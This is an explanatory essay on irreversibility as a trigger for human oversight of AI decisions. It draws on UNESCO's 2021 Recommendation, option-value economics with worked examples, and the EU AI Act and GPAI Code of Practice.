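# Irreversibility as a Trigger for Human Oversight of AI Decisions, and the Problem of Recognising Irreversible Social Change

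## What the rule says and what "irreversible" can mean

An irreversibility trigger is a rule that requires human oversight of an AI system when the effects of its decisions are difficult or impossible to undo. Human oversight means any arrangement in which people can monitor, approve, correct or stop the system. Such rules exist in international ethics texts and in national policies for public agencies, including Canada's, which uses a scored threshold. They all depend on the word "irreversible", which people use in several senses.

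UNESCO's member states adopted a global version of the rule on 23 November 2021, in paragraph 26 of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The rule covers any decision "understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse", as well as possible matters of life and death. In these cases "final human determination should apply", meaning that a person, not an AI system, should make the final decision.

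States are not obliged to follow the text. In the preamble, the member states recommend that governments apply it "on a voluntary basis". According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Russia asked for those words and the other delegations accepted them, although several thought the point was already implied.

### The sentence in paragraph 26

Paragraph 26 uses the word "understood" without specifying who must understand. It could be the engineer who builds the system, the department that buys it, the official whose name is on the decision letter, or the person who receives the letter. The rest of the paragraph concerns the choice to use AI at all and the choice of method, which suggests that whoever selects the system must have this understanding before switching it on. The person who receives the letter may know far more about what the decision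 will do, but has no part in selecting the system.

The rule can be read in two ways when nobody understood that a decision was irreversible. On a literal reading, the trigger depends on belief. If a department honestly thought it could reverse its decisions, no human had to decide, and learning a year later that it was wrong does not create a duty retroactively. On a stricter reading, the department first had to find out whether it could reverse them. Paragraph 25 gives some support to the stricter reading, since it calls for risk assessment wherever harm is possible to people, rights, communities, society at large or ecosystems. But the drafters did not link the two paragraphs, and no court has the job of linking them because the text is voluntary.

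The rule also leaves unclear whose impact counts. The list in paragraph 25 is broad enough to include a whole society or a river. But paragraph 26 attaches the impact to "decisions", so it is not clear how the rule would cover an effect that thousands of small choices produce together. (How reversible decisions add up to lasting social change is a separate subject.) The word "impact" is also neutral, so it isn't limited to harm. A successful amputation is irreversible, and few people would call it damage, but most patients would still want a surgeon to decide on it.

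Paragraph 26 does not define "final human determination". The plainest meaning is that a person makes the last decision before the effect occurs. A weaker meaning would let a manager approve an automated system once and treat every later output as covered. That reading cannot be right, or would at least make the sentence pointless, because paragraph 36 already reserves to humans the decision to cede control to AI "in limited contexts". So the person has to decide on the particular case. The drafters left open how much the person must know about the case and how long they must spend examining it.

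Paragraph 35 covers "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", as well as oversight by individuals. Public oversight could involve parliaments, auditors, journalists and the groups that a system affects. They do not decide individual cases, but they can notice patterns across thousands of cases that no case officer sees.

### How irreversibility joined life and death

The drafting papers place the arrival of the clause within about eight weeks in the spring of 2021.

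A group of 24 independent experts wrote the text in 2020. In an early version, their paragraph on choosing an AI method set out three tests but didn't mention who decides. They then held a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. In UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, the experts asked for final human determination only in "life and death decisions". Forty-eight states and two observers commented on that draft, and UNESCO's secretariat incorporated their comments in January and February 2021.

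The narrow wording remained through all this. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a commentary of 30 April, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital quoted it from the draft that states were then considering. The group objected that life-and-death decisions were a very narrow set of cases. It wanted a human determination wherever an AI decision seriously affects someone's human rights, such as in criminal sentencing.

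Delegates had covered only a small part of the text at their April session, so the next round of talks began at paragraph 26. Over three weeks, they spent more than 40 hours going through 108 paragraphs and more than 300 amendments. The plenary approved most of the results paragraph by paragraph between 21 and 25 June, and by then the text included the clause on impacts that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The clause remained after the General Conference in November. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), in *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), noted that Russia, China and others raised further points there, but that the content did not change in substance.

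The record doesn't show why the states added the clause. UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded disputes over privacy, gender, whistle-blowers and legal personality for AI systems, but none over this clause. Some delegation may have shared GPD's complaint. If so, the states chose a different remedy from the one GPD had proposed, because a test of seriousness and a test of reversibility cover different cases. A prison sentence, for example, is grave but partly reversible, since a court can quash it and release the prisoner. GPD was still dissatisfied in its second *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published that August on the final text. It now asked for human determination wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights.

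The states have made two other relevant additions since September 2020. In paragraph 36 they wrote that, as a rule, life and death decisions should not go to AI systems, but they added no such rule for irreversible effects. In paragraph 40 they used reversibility again, writing that users should get a meaningful explanation of a decision unless its effect on them is "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". This threshold is lower than the one for a human decision in paragraph 26, so when an effect is neither easy nor difficult to reverse, the user can be owed an explanation but not a human decision.

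### Approval, monitoring and review

People can step in before, during or after an automated action. With prior approval, the system proposes an action and takes it only if a person agrees. With monitoring, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With review, a person looks at the case after the system has acted, usually because of a complaint, and corrects the result if it was wrong.

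The UNESCO text gives some support to all of these. Paragraph 26 points to prior approval. Paragraph 12 calls for thorough monitoring throughout a system's life, but it doesn't give the people monitoring the power to stop anything. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to take their case to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision".

The usefulness of each form of oversight depends on reversibility. A reviewer can correct only what can still be repaired. Monitoring works when harm builds up more slowly than the supervisor reacts, so a supervisor can stop a run of wrongful letters after the first hundred but not a deletion that takes a millisecond. Prior approval is the only form that reliably comes before the first loss, but it also takes the most work, because a person has to check every case, including those the system got right.

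When nobody can undo an effect, the "final" human decision must come before the effect occurs. An appeals officer who rules on the case a year later makes the last decision in time, but that ruling comes too late to protect anyone from the effect.

### Senses of "irreversible"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) and again in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Even an hour spent on hold to a benefits office can't be recovered. If the rule used "irreversible" in this sense, a person would have to decide every case, and the trigger wouldn't separate cases that need human oversight from those that don't.

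Sunstein described two narrower ideas of irreversibility. The first concerns flexibility: a step is irreversible if it closes off options that people may want once they know more, and precautions are valuable because they keep those options open. The second concerns losses so distinctive, even unique, that they differ in kind from ordinary ones. A step can be irreversible in one sense but not the other. For example, a company that invests in a factory it can never resell loses flexibility but nothing unique.

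Philosophers had already distinguished several meanings of irreversibility. In *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001), Humphrey discussed three of them and some of their problems. In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), Manson separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked what sort of thing each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. For decisions about people, it helps to divide irreversibility slightly differently, into physical, practical, legal and moral kinds.

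An effect is physically irreversible when no process can restore the earlier state, as with death. In thermodynamics, a system can return to its starting state after an irreversible process even though its surroundings do not. A freezer can refreeze melted ice, but doing so warms the kitchen, so someone who looks only at the ice would wrongly conclude that everything had recovered.

A change is irreversible in practice when undoing it would take too much money or effort. For example, a hospital could in principle reassemble a surgical team whose members have since taken jobs in four different cities, but it won't.

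Legal irreversibility comes from rules about finality, such as a deadline for appeals or the protection that many legal systems give to a buyer who acted in good faith. A decision can remain legally reversible after it has done practical harm that can't be undone. For example, a judge can annul a deportation order long after the deported person has lost a job and a marriage because of it. Conversely, a mistake that an official could fix in five minutes may stand forever because the deadline for challenging it has passed.

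In the moral sense, a loss is irreversible when nothing can adequately replace what was lost. Unlike a lost banknote, a lost photograph of a dead parent has no substitute. A better photograph of someone else's parent would not replace it, and an offer of money may add insult. Calling such a loss irreversible is a value judgement as well as a report of fact. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic review of environmental science, where the terms can carry norms as well as descriptions. An official who ticks "reversible" on a form may also be making a value judgement without noticing.

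*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) offers the most usable account of how these considerations fit together. It defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. The degree depends on how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how far something else can substitute for what is lost.

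An assessor must settle substitutability first, because the cost of reversal has no definite value until someone decides how much weight to give to the strict identity of the lost thing and how much to its function. Restoration returns what was lost, while compensation gives something else in its place. An equivalent object therefore counts as restoration if only function matters, but as compensation if identity matters. Once the assessor has chosen a standard *s*, the reversal cost *C*(*s*, *t*) is in principle measurable. It is the money, time, effort and loss needed to get back to the earlier state, or close to it, at time *t*. A looser standard lowers this cost, and delay often raises it, sometimes suddenly.

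Verbruggen argues that cost–benefit analysis is useful for simpler problems but falters on complex ones, where the trade-offs are not monetary.

### A benefit stopped by mistake

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to detect people who no longer qualify for support. On 1 January the system wrongly stops a claimant's benefit of €900 a month. The claimant has no savings and pays €700 a month in rent. On 31 December the agency admits the error and repays the twelve missed payments with simple interest at 5% a year. The payments were on average six and a half months late, so the interest is €292.50 and the total is €11,092.50.

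| Date | The claimant's situation | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | First payment missing | €900 |
| 31 March | Three rents unpaid, landlord threatens eviction | €2,700 in missed benefit, of which €2,100 clears the rent and saves the home |
| 31 May | Evicted | €4,500 in missed benefit, plus a deposit, a move and the landlord's consent to a new lease |
| 31 December | Homeless, with a new tenant in the flat | €11,092.50 for the money; the old flat only if the new tenant leaves |

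By the end of the year, the agency has spent five times what it would have cost to save the tenancy in March, and the claimant still has no home.

Whether the stopped benefit is reversible depends on what "reversible" means. It is physically reversible, since the flat still exists and the claimant could live in it. In practice, someone would have to persuade the new tenant to leave. Legally, the agency has cancelled its decision retroactively, but the cancellation does not bind the landlord, who evicted a tenant for unpaid rent, or the new tenant, who signed a valid lease. The moral answer depends on what happened during those months. If a child changed schools twice, or the claimant's health broke down, few people would accept that €292.50 makes up for the harm.

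The answer also depends on whose position one examines. The agency's books balance again, apart from the interest. The landlord may have lost a few months' rent. Giving the claimant the old flat back would force the new tenant out, as the claimant was. The lasting loss is visible only from the claimant's position, and the claimant is the person least likely to have been present when the agency classified the decision.

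Compensation is also different from restoration. Paying the €10,800 in arrears restores the money, because euros are interchangeable, and the interest compensates for the delay. Money can only compensate for the loss of the home. A similar flat in the same street would provide most of what the old one did, so the agency could still reverse its mistake by finding one if reversal only requires restoring the home's function. If the claimant must get the same flat back, reversal became impossible when the new tenant signed. The answer also depends on the time horizon. Five years later, the claimant may live somewhere better, with the function fully restored, but will still have spent a year without a home.

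The three forms of oversight in this example come at different times. An officer who had to approve stopping the payments could have refused before 1 January, without harming anyone. A supervisor who watched for threats of eviction among people whose payments had stopped could have acted in March, and the reviewer became involved in December.

It is unclear whether paragraph 26 would have put the officer there. The system's designers could have argued correctly that an agency can always repay money, but repayment may not undo the harm to a claimant with no savings. For a claimant with a year's rent in the bank, the same error would have been a nuisance. The agency therefore cannot sort its decisions by type alone. It could have a person review every decision to stop payments, or it could identify in advance the claimants who could not manage without the money, which would require data on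 rent and savings that it may not hold. It could also keep paying until a person has reviewed the case. The agency would then bear the risk of a permanent loss, because it may never recover money from people who turn out not to have been entitled to it.

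## Why irreversible effects may deserve more caution

An agency that keeps paying a benefit until a person has reviewed the case spends money to delay a decision. In the 1970s economists worked out when such a delay is worth the money. Their argument doesn't assume that people dislike risk or give nature special value, and it provides the most exact reason for treating irreversible effects differently from others. The precautionary argument made in treaties and by philosophers often supports the same caution, but on other grounds.

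### The forest and the ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to judge a project that would permanently destroy part of the environment. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They don't yet know how much the forest will be worth in future. If they log it now, they can't act on what they learn later, whereas if they keep it, they can still log it next year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

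Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners commonly replace an uncertain future value with its average and then calculate as if that average were certain. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

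Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can build a factory today, at a cost it will never recover, or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The opportunity to build resembles a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value among the costs of building.

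These arguments apply only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, stresses that delay has no benefit if no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

### A worked example

Suppose a public agency is considering an AI system that would replace its case officers. Once the officers have taken other jobs, the agency can't get them back, so deployment is irreversible in practice. The system would save €4 million in the first year. After that, the agency would either gain €20 million or lose €14 million, with equal probability, depending on how the system handles difficult cases. A neighbouring country already runs the same system, and its results will show by the end of the year which outcome to expect. Not deploying is worth zero, and the agency values later money as highly as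 money now.

| Choice (€ million) | Good news | Bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, irreversibly | 24 | −10 | 7 |
| Wait for the news, then decide | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, but deploy without any news | 20 | −14 | 3 |
| Deploy now, with free withdrawal | 24 | 4 | 14 |

By waiting, the agency gives up the first year's 4 but avoids the loss of 14, and it comes out 3 ahead. If the officers were only on leave and could return at no cost, the agency could deploy now, keep the 4 and, if the news was bad, withdraw the system before the loss occurred. The system's possible gains and losses would be the same in that case, so irreversibility alone accounts for the gap between 14 and 7.

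The quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. To calculate it, compare two agencies that both wait, of which only one will receive the news. The informed agency has 10. The uninformed one has to go by the average, and since 3 is better than nothing, it deploys in the second year and has 3. If *X* is the result after the first year and E is the average, then

quasi-option value = E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*]) = 10 − 3 = 7.

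Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value is never negative, because an agency that decides after the news arrives does at least as well on average as one that decides before it. The value grows with uncertainty. If the possible results were +30 and −24, the average would still be 3 and irreversible deployment would be worth 7, but waiting would be worth 15 and the quasi-option value would be 12.

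Waiting costs the agency the first year's savings, so it is not always the right choice. If those savings are *b*, irreversible deployment is worth *b* + 3 and waiting is worth 10, so deploying immediately is better once *b* exceeds 7. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that investing now is justified only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

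The threshold of 7 is the quasi-option value. Irreversible deployment happens to be worth 7 in this example too, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest a tie. The correct test, given in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), is whether the value of deploying now exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of deploying later without any news. Here that sum is 7 + 3 = 10, and deploying now is worth only 7, so the agency should wait.

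Economists also use a second measure with a similar name. Dixit and Pindyck compare the best plan when waiting is possible, worth 10, with the best plan when the choice is now or never, worth 7. Their option value is therefore 3. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. In the example the measures differ by exactly the 4 that the agency gives up by waiting. The news is worth 7 to an agency that has already decided to wait, while an agency that is still free to deploy should pay at most 3 for the chance to wait and learn. (The OECD chapter calls this second figure the quasi-option value, so published estimates are not always comparable.)

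Most deployments can be withdrawn, but at some cost. If withdrawal costs *c*, the agency pays it only after bad news, so deploying now is worth 14 − *c*/2. That is better than waiting as long as *c* is below 8. The agency therefore needs only a rough estimate of what withdrawal would cost, and doesn't have to decide whether its system is "reversible".

The example also assumes that the agency learns by waiting. If no other country used the system, the agency would learn nothing from a year's delay and should deploy at once, since 7 is more than 3. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study the harder case in which an AI firm learns partly as time passes and partly by scaling up, which it can't undo. They show that a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives society the best guarantee in the worst case. A pilot is a simpler compromise. If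 a small trial would reveal as much as the neighbour's results, it would be worth up to 3 to the agency. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, adds that a trial, unlike waiting, may build skills within the organisation.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices like this one, and for projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their scale. The result can fail when a decision-maker chooses the scale freely and benefits don't rise in proportion to it.

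### What a human approval has to add

The argument so far supports waiting, but not having a person make the decision. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, tries to supply a reason for that, arguing that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a single calculation. This criticism is fair for a system that looks only at averages, as Henry's planners did. But the 10 in the table is also an expected value, and a system that planned over both years would calculate it and wait.

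Human approval therefore helps only if the reviewer contributes something the system lacked. Suppose a reviewer rules on the irreversible deployment immediately, so no savings are lost. If the reviewer approves everything, the deployment is worth 7, minus the cost of the reviewer's time. A perfect reviewer would allow only the good deployment, which is worth 24 half the time, or 12 on average, an improvement of 5.

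Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two. If a reviewer judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the system is good or bad, the deployment is worth 17*q* − 5 on average. This exceeds 7 only when *q* is above 12/17, or about 71%. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss but still lowers the value from 7 to 5.2, because wrongly refusing a good system forfeits a large benefit. Whether an approval step helps therefore depends on how accurate reviewers are in practice, which is an empirical question.

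A reviewer may add a fact. In the case of the wrongly stopped benefit, an officer who telephones the claimant and hears about the unpaid rent has information the system lacked, while an officer who just reads the system's summary and clicks "approve" does not. The reviewer may also add judgement, for instance about whether a claimant would accept another flat in place of the old one.

Li also argues that humans should make some decisions because law and professional practice require a named person to answer for them. A doctor who signs a diagnosis takes responsibility for it, even if an algorithm would have produced the same words. That may be a good reason to require a signature, but it also applies to reversible decisions, and a signature doesn't make a decision more accurate.

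The timing of the approval matters too, because people grow attached to what they have started. Sunstein describes a 1989 ruling on environmental impact statements by Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals judge. Breyer reasoned that the harm occurs when officials decide without the analysis, since they are unlikely to tear down a project once it is built. The same reluctance would reduce the value of a "reversible" AI deployment. The figure of 14 assumes that the agency would withdraw the system after bad news. If it failed to do so more than four times in seven, it would have done better to wait.

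### The precautionary version

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is not yet certain. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) treats this as a weak and sensible form of the precautionary principle, since a regulator may have good grounds to act without decisive proof.

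Because Principle 15 uses the word "or", it covers grave damage that is temporary as well as irreversible damage that may not be grave. France's Loi Barnier of 1995 is narrower. As Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote it, the law covers damage that is both "large and irreversible" and allows only measures "at an acceptable cost". Both texts remove one excuse for inaction, but neither specifies how much a regulator should spend on precaution.

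Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies the option argument to cases where regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is. He argues that they should pay a premium to keep the ability to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as paying to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. Freezing the status quo means leaving a forest alone, but for climate change it means acting early, because greenhouse gases build up while governments study them. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest emissions cuts now would buy the option of stopping or slowing warming more cheaply later.

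The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in 1979 with his "heuristics of fear". In Li's summary, Jonas held that when consequences are irreversible, it is rational to give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes. The worked example shows how this differs from the option argument. If the agency counts the possible loss of 14 at *w* times its size, irreversible deployment is worth 14 − 7*w*. This is zero when *w* is 2, and the agency should refuse at any higher weight.

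The two approaches lead to different decisions when nobody expects to learn anything. Under the option argument, the agency should then deploy, because waiting has no advantage and the odds are in its favour. A follower of Jonas who gives the loss more than double weight would keep refusing to deploy. Jonas's approach is better suited to a loss so great that no one could learn from it or recover afterwards. But it doesn't specify the weight, and a decision-maker who set it high enough could reject almost anything.

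### Objections and replies

Irreversibility may be a reason for special caution even if, as Sunstein noted, every loss is in a sense irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that the important difference is whether people can repair the effects of a decision, and at what cost. A manufacturer that makes too many goods this month can make fewer next month, but one that builds too large a plant can't easily get its money back.

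Fisher and Krutilla's main example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. If Congress protects the geysers by law, it can later repeal the law and allow geothermal power stations. If the power stations are built first, underground pressure will eventually fall, the geysers will stop, and no one will be able to restart them. Time passes under either decision, but only preservation leaves the other choice open.

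This reply replaces a sharp line with a scale of costs. The option argument can work with a scale because the reversal cost is a number in its calculation. But a legal trigger needs a cut-off, because an official has to know whether a human must approve the case. The theory doesn't provide one, so whoever writes the rule has to choose it.

Delay can also cause irreversible loss. If a hospital withholds an AI system for detecting sepsis until a committee finishes its study, patients whom the system would have saved may die. American courts faced the same difficulty in environmental cases. Some appeals courts presumed that they should halt projects that broke environmental law. According to Sunstein, they made an exception where a halt would itself do irreparable harm, for example by keeping loggers from removing diseased trees before the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected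 the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

The option argument can accommodate this objection if the assessor counts everything lost by waiting. Lives lost during the delay belong in *b* and may easily push it above the threshold. The opportunity may also disappear. If there is more than a 30% chance that the agency's AI system will no longer be available next year, waiting is worth less than 7 and the agency should deploy now. A trigger based only on what an AI system does, and not on what happens to people while their cases wait for a human, would miss both kinds of loss.

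Regulation also creates sunk costs. A power company can't recover what it spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes on climate policy, thought it unclear in the abstract whether such conditions call for investing sooner or later. Sunstein would estimate the size and likelihood of the losses on both sides. For climate change, he judged that the irreversible losses from warming justified the sunk costs of reducing emissions.

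A human approval requirement is fairly easy to reverse, because an agency can drop a useless approval step and give the reviewers other work. A ban that drives a developer out of business is much harder to undo. But even a temporary precaution imposes burdens, and Sunstein points out that these may fall on the people least able to bear them. For example, keeping the agency's options open could leave a claimant with no savings waiting three weeks for an officer to approve a first payment.

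Severity may matter more than reversibility. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but wisdom teeth don't need special protection. On this view, permanence matters only because it makes serious harms worse. The worked example partly supports him, because dividing every amount by 1,000 reduces the quasi-option value from €7 million to €7,000, which might not pay for a careful review.

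The few field studies that the OECD chapter reviews differ on how much quasi-option value matters. In Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues asked people what they would pay for cleaner water now, and what they would pay if they could first wait a year to learn more. Giving up the chance to learn accounted for more than 75% of the average amount people would pay, though the sample was only 158.

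Severity still can't replace reversibility as a test. The possible loss is 14 whether or not the agency can withdraw its system, so a regulator who looked only at the size of the loss would treat the two deployments alike. The regulator would either block a system that the agency could safely try or approve one that it could never withdraw. A rule that used only reversibility would also fail, because it would send trivial permanent effects to a human and let grave temporary ones through without review.

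All these calculations put the loss on the same scale as the savings. Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, which concerns losses that differ in kind, gives reason to question this. He accepts that people trade such things against money and that a unique good is not infinitely valuable, but he thinks they should know what they are trading. The agency's €14 million is simply a sum of money if it represents benefits paid to the wrong people, but if it represents families who lost their homes, the official who entered the figure first had to decide what a home is worth.

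## How laws and international frameworks use reversibility

Economic theory doesn't provide the cut-off that a legal rule needs, and drafters in Europe and at the United Nations have rarely set one for individual decisions. UNESCO's voluntary rule is unusual in calling for a human decision because a particular effect is hard to undo. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission considers reversibility when choosing which uses of AI to put on a list, and every system on that list needs human oversight. Other instruments use reversibility to rank risks, while the EU's data protection law requires human involvement without mentioning reversibility.

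### Article 7 and the high-risk list

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety checks, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and border control.

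The European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the original list, but Article 7 lets the Commission add a use in one of the eight areas if that use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. To judge this, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, given the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

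This wording is current. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended much of the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 7 or to Article 14, which covers human oversight.

The proviso about harm is a legal fiction. For example, if a university wrongly refuses an applicant and corrects the mistake the same afternoon, the refusal was easy to reverse in any ordinary sense, but the Commission must still treat it as not easily reversible if it harmed the applicant's right to education.

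The proviso prevents an agency from arguing, for example, that wrongly stopping a benefit is easy to reverse because the money can be repaid. The Commission's original 2021 proposal applied the proviso only to health and safety. A company could therefore have argued that refusing someone a job or a loan is easy to reverse, since such refusals rarely injure anyone physically. Lawmakers closed that gap by adding fundamental rights.

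The proviso also makes the criterion nearly redundant. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under the proviso no such harm counts as easily reversible. On a strict reading, the criterion therefore gives the same result for every candidate and can't be used to compare them. On a looser reading, the Commission could still distinguish outcomes that are hard to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse. That would be more useful, since a death is more permanent than a wrongly refused loan, but the text gives no scale for making the distinction.

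The Commission must also consider how effective the remedies in existing EU law are, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". A victim's right to sue for money therefore doesn't count in favour of leaving a use off the list. This is much the same as the distinction between restoration and compensation, though the drafters did not use those words.

The Commission also applies these criteria when it considers removing a use from the list. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Harm to a protected interest counts as not easily reversible, even if a product has an excellent "undo" function. A developer therefore could not rely on the reversibility criterion to get its product's category removed, and would do better to show that the harm no longer happens.

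Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, and the only amending law in that version is the Omnibus. The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to add or remove uses by its own decision, so nobody knows how much weight it would give to reversibility.

### Oversight by category under Article 14

Once a use is on the list, the law doesn't require anyone to check whether a particular decision can be undone. Article 14 requires providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its application to Annex III systems has been postponed to December 2027. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question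 it. They must also be able to override or reverse an output, or stop the system.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act concerns "outcomes", whereas Article 14 lets an overseer reverse an "output". In an admissions office, the output is the word "refused" in a database, which an officer can change in seconds, but the outcome may be a year of study that the student can't get back. A system can therefore meet this part of Article 14 even if its effects are permanent, provided that someone could have overruled it.

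Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is prior approval in the full sense, but it depends on the type of system rather than on whether the action can be reversed, so police would need both checks even to offer someone directions. EU or national law can also lift the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to detention or deportation.

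Reversibility could still influence oversight indirectly, because Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider might reasonably conclude that a person should approve actions with permanent effects in advance and only monitor the rest. But the provider could also reach that conclusion because the effects are severe or because the system acts with little supervision, and the article doesn't require a separate assessment of reversibility.

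A list has practical advantages over a rule like UNESCO's. Deployers can learn their duties before they handle their first case, and those duties don't depend on what they believed about reversibility. Officials don't have to argue about whether a year's delay is "difficult to reverse". But the list includes some decisions that are easy to undo and leaves out some that are irreversible.

A system in a listed area is also exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement first, and must document its reasons, register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The test is based on significant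 risk and influence on the decision, and reversibility is again not a separate criterion.

The European Commission was supposed to explain these rules by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission was due to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will classify systems, and expects national authorities to follow them.

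A category-based rule can leave out systems whose mistakes are hard to reverse. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classes automated admissions as high-risk, even where the system only makes a recommendation that could influence the result. It doesn't class a university chatbot that answers questions about the application process as high-risk, because the chatbot gives general information and doesn't decide anything. But if the chatbot gives an applicant the wrong deadline and the university bars late applications, the applicant loses a year, just as someone wrongly refused by an algorithm would. The chatbot's user may also have less chance of getting that year back, because there is no refusal to appeal.

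### Difficulty of reversal in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and often underlie other companies' products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives providers of these models a way to show that they comply with the rules. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks that arise from the most powerful capabilities and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market.

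Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. These characteristics are essential, whereas difficulty of reversal is only a contributing characteristic, like speed and the capacity to set off other risks. A risk of vast harm may therefore be systemic even if engineers could repair the damage in a month, and permanent harm that stays small does not qualify.

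The Code defines this characteristic more fully than the AI Act does. A risk has it if the changes persist after the harm has happened and need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or can never be reversed. This definition is close to the idea of a reversal cost, though "extraordinary" is a high threshold. It also allows for harm to society as a whole, which a rule about individual decisions does not easily cover.

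Companies judge for themselves whether a risk fits this description, and must report their assessments to the Commission's AI Office. A finding that harm would be hard to reverse should affect how they identify risks and therefore how they contain them, but it doesn't require a person to approve anything the model does. The Code lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk, so companies must examine weak oversight whether or not its effects would be permanent.

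Irreversibility has a more definite consequence when something has already gone wrong. The time a company has for its first report to the authorities depends on the type of incident:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
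| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

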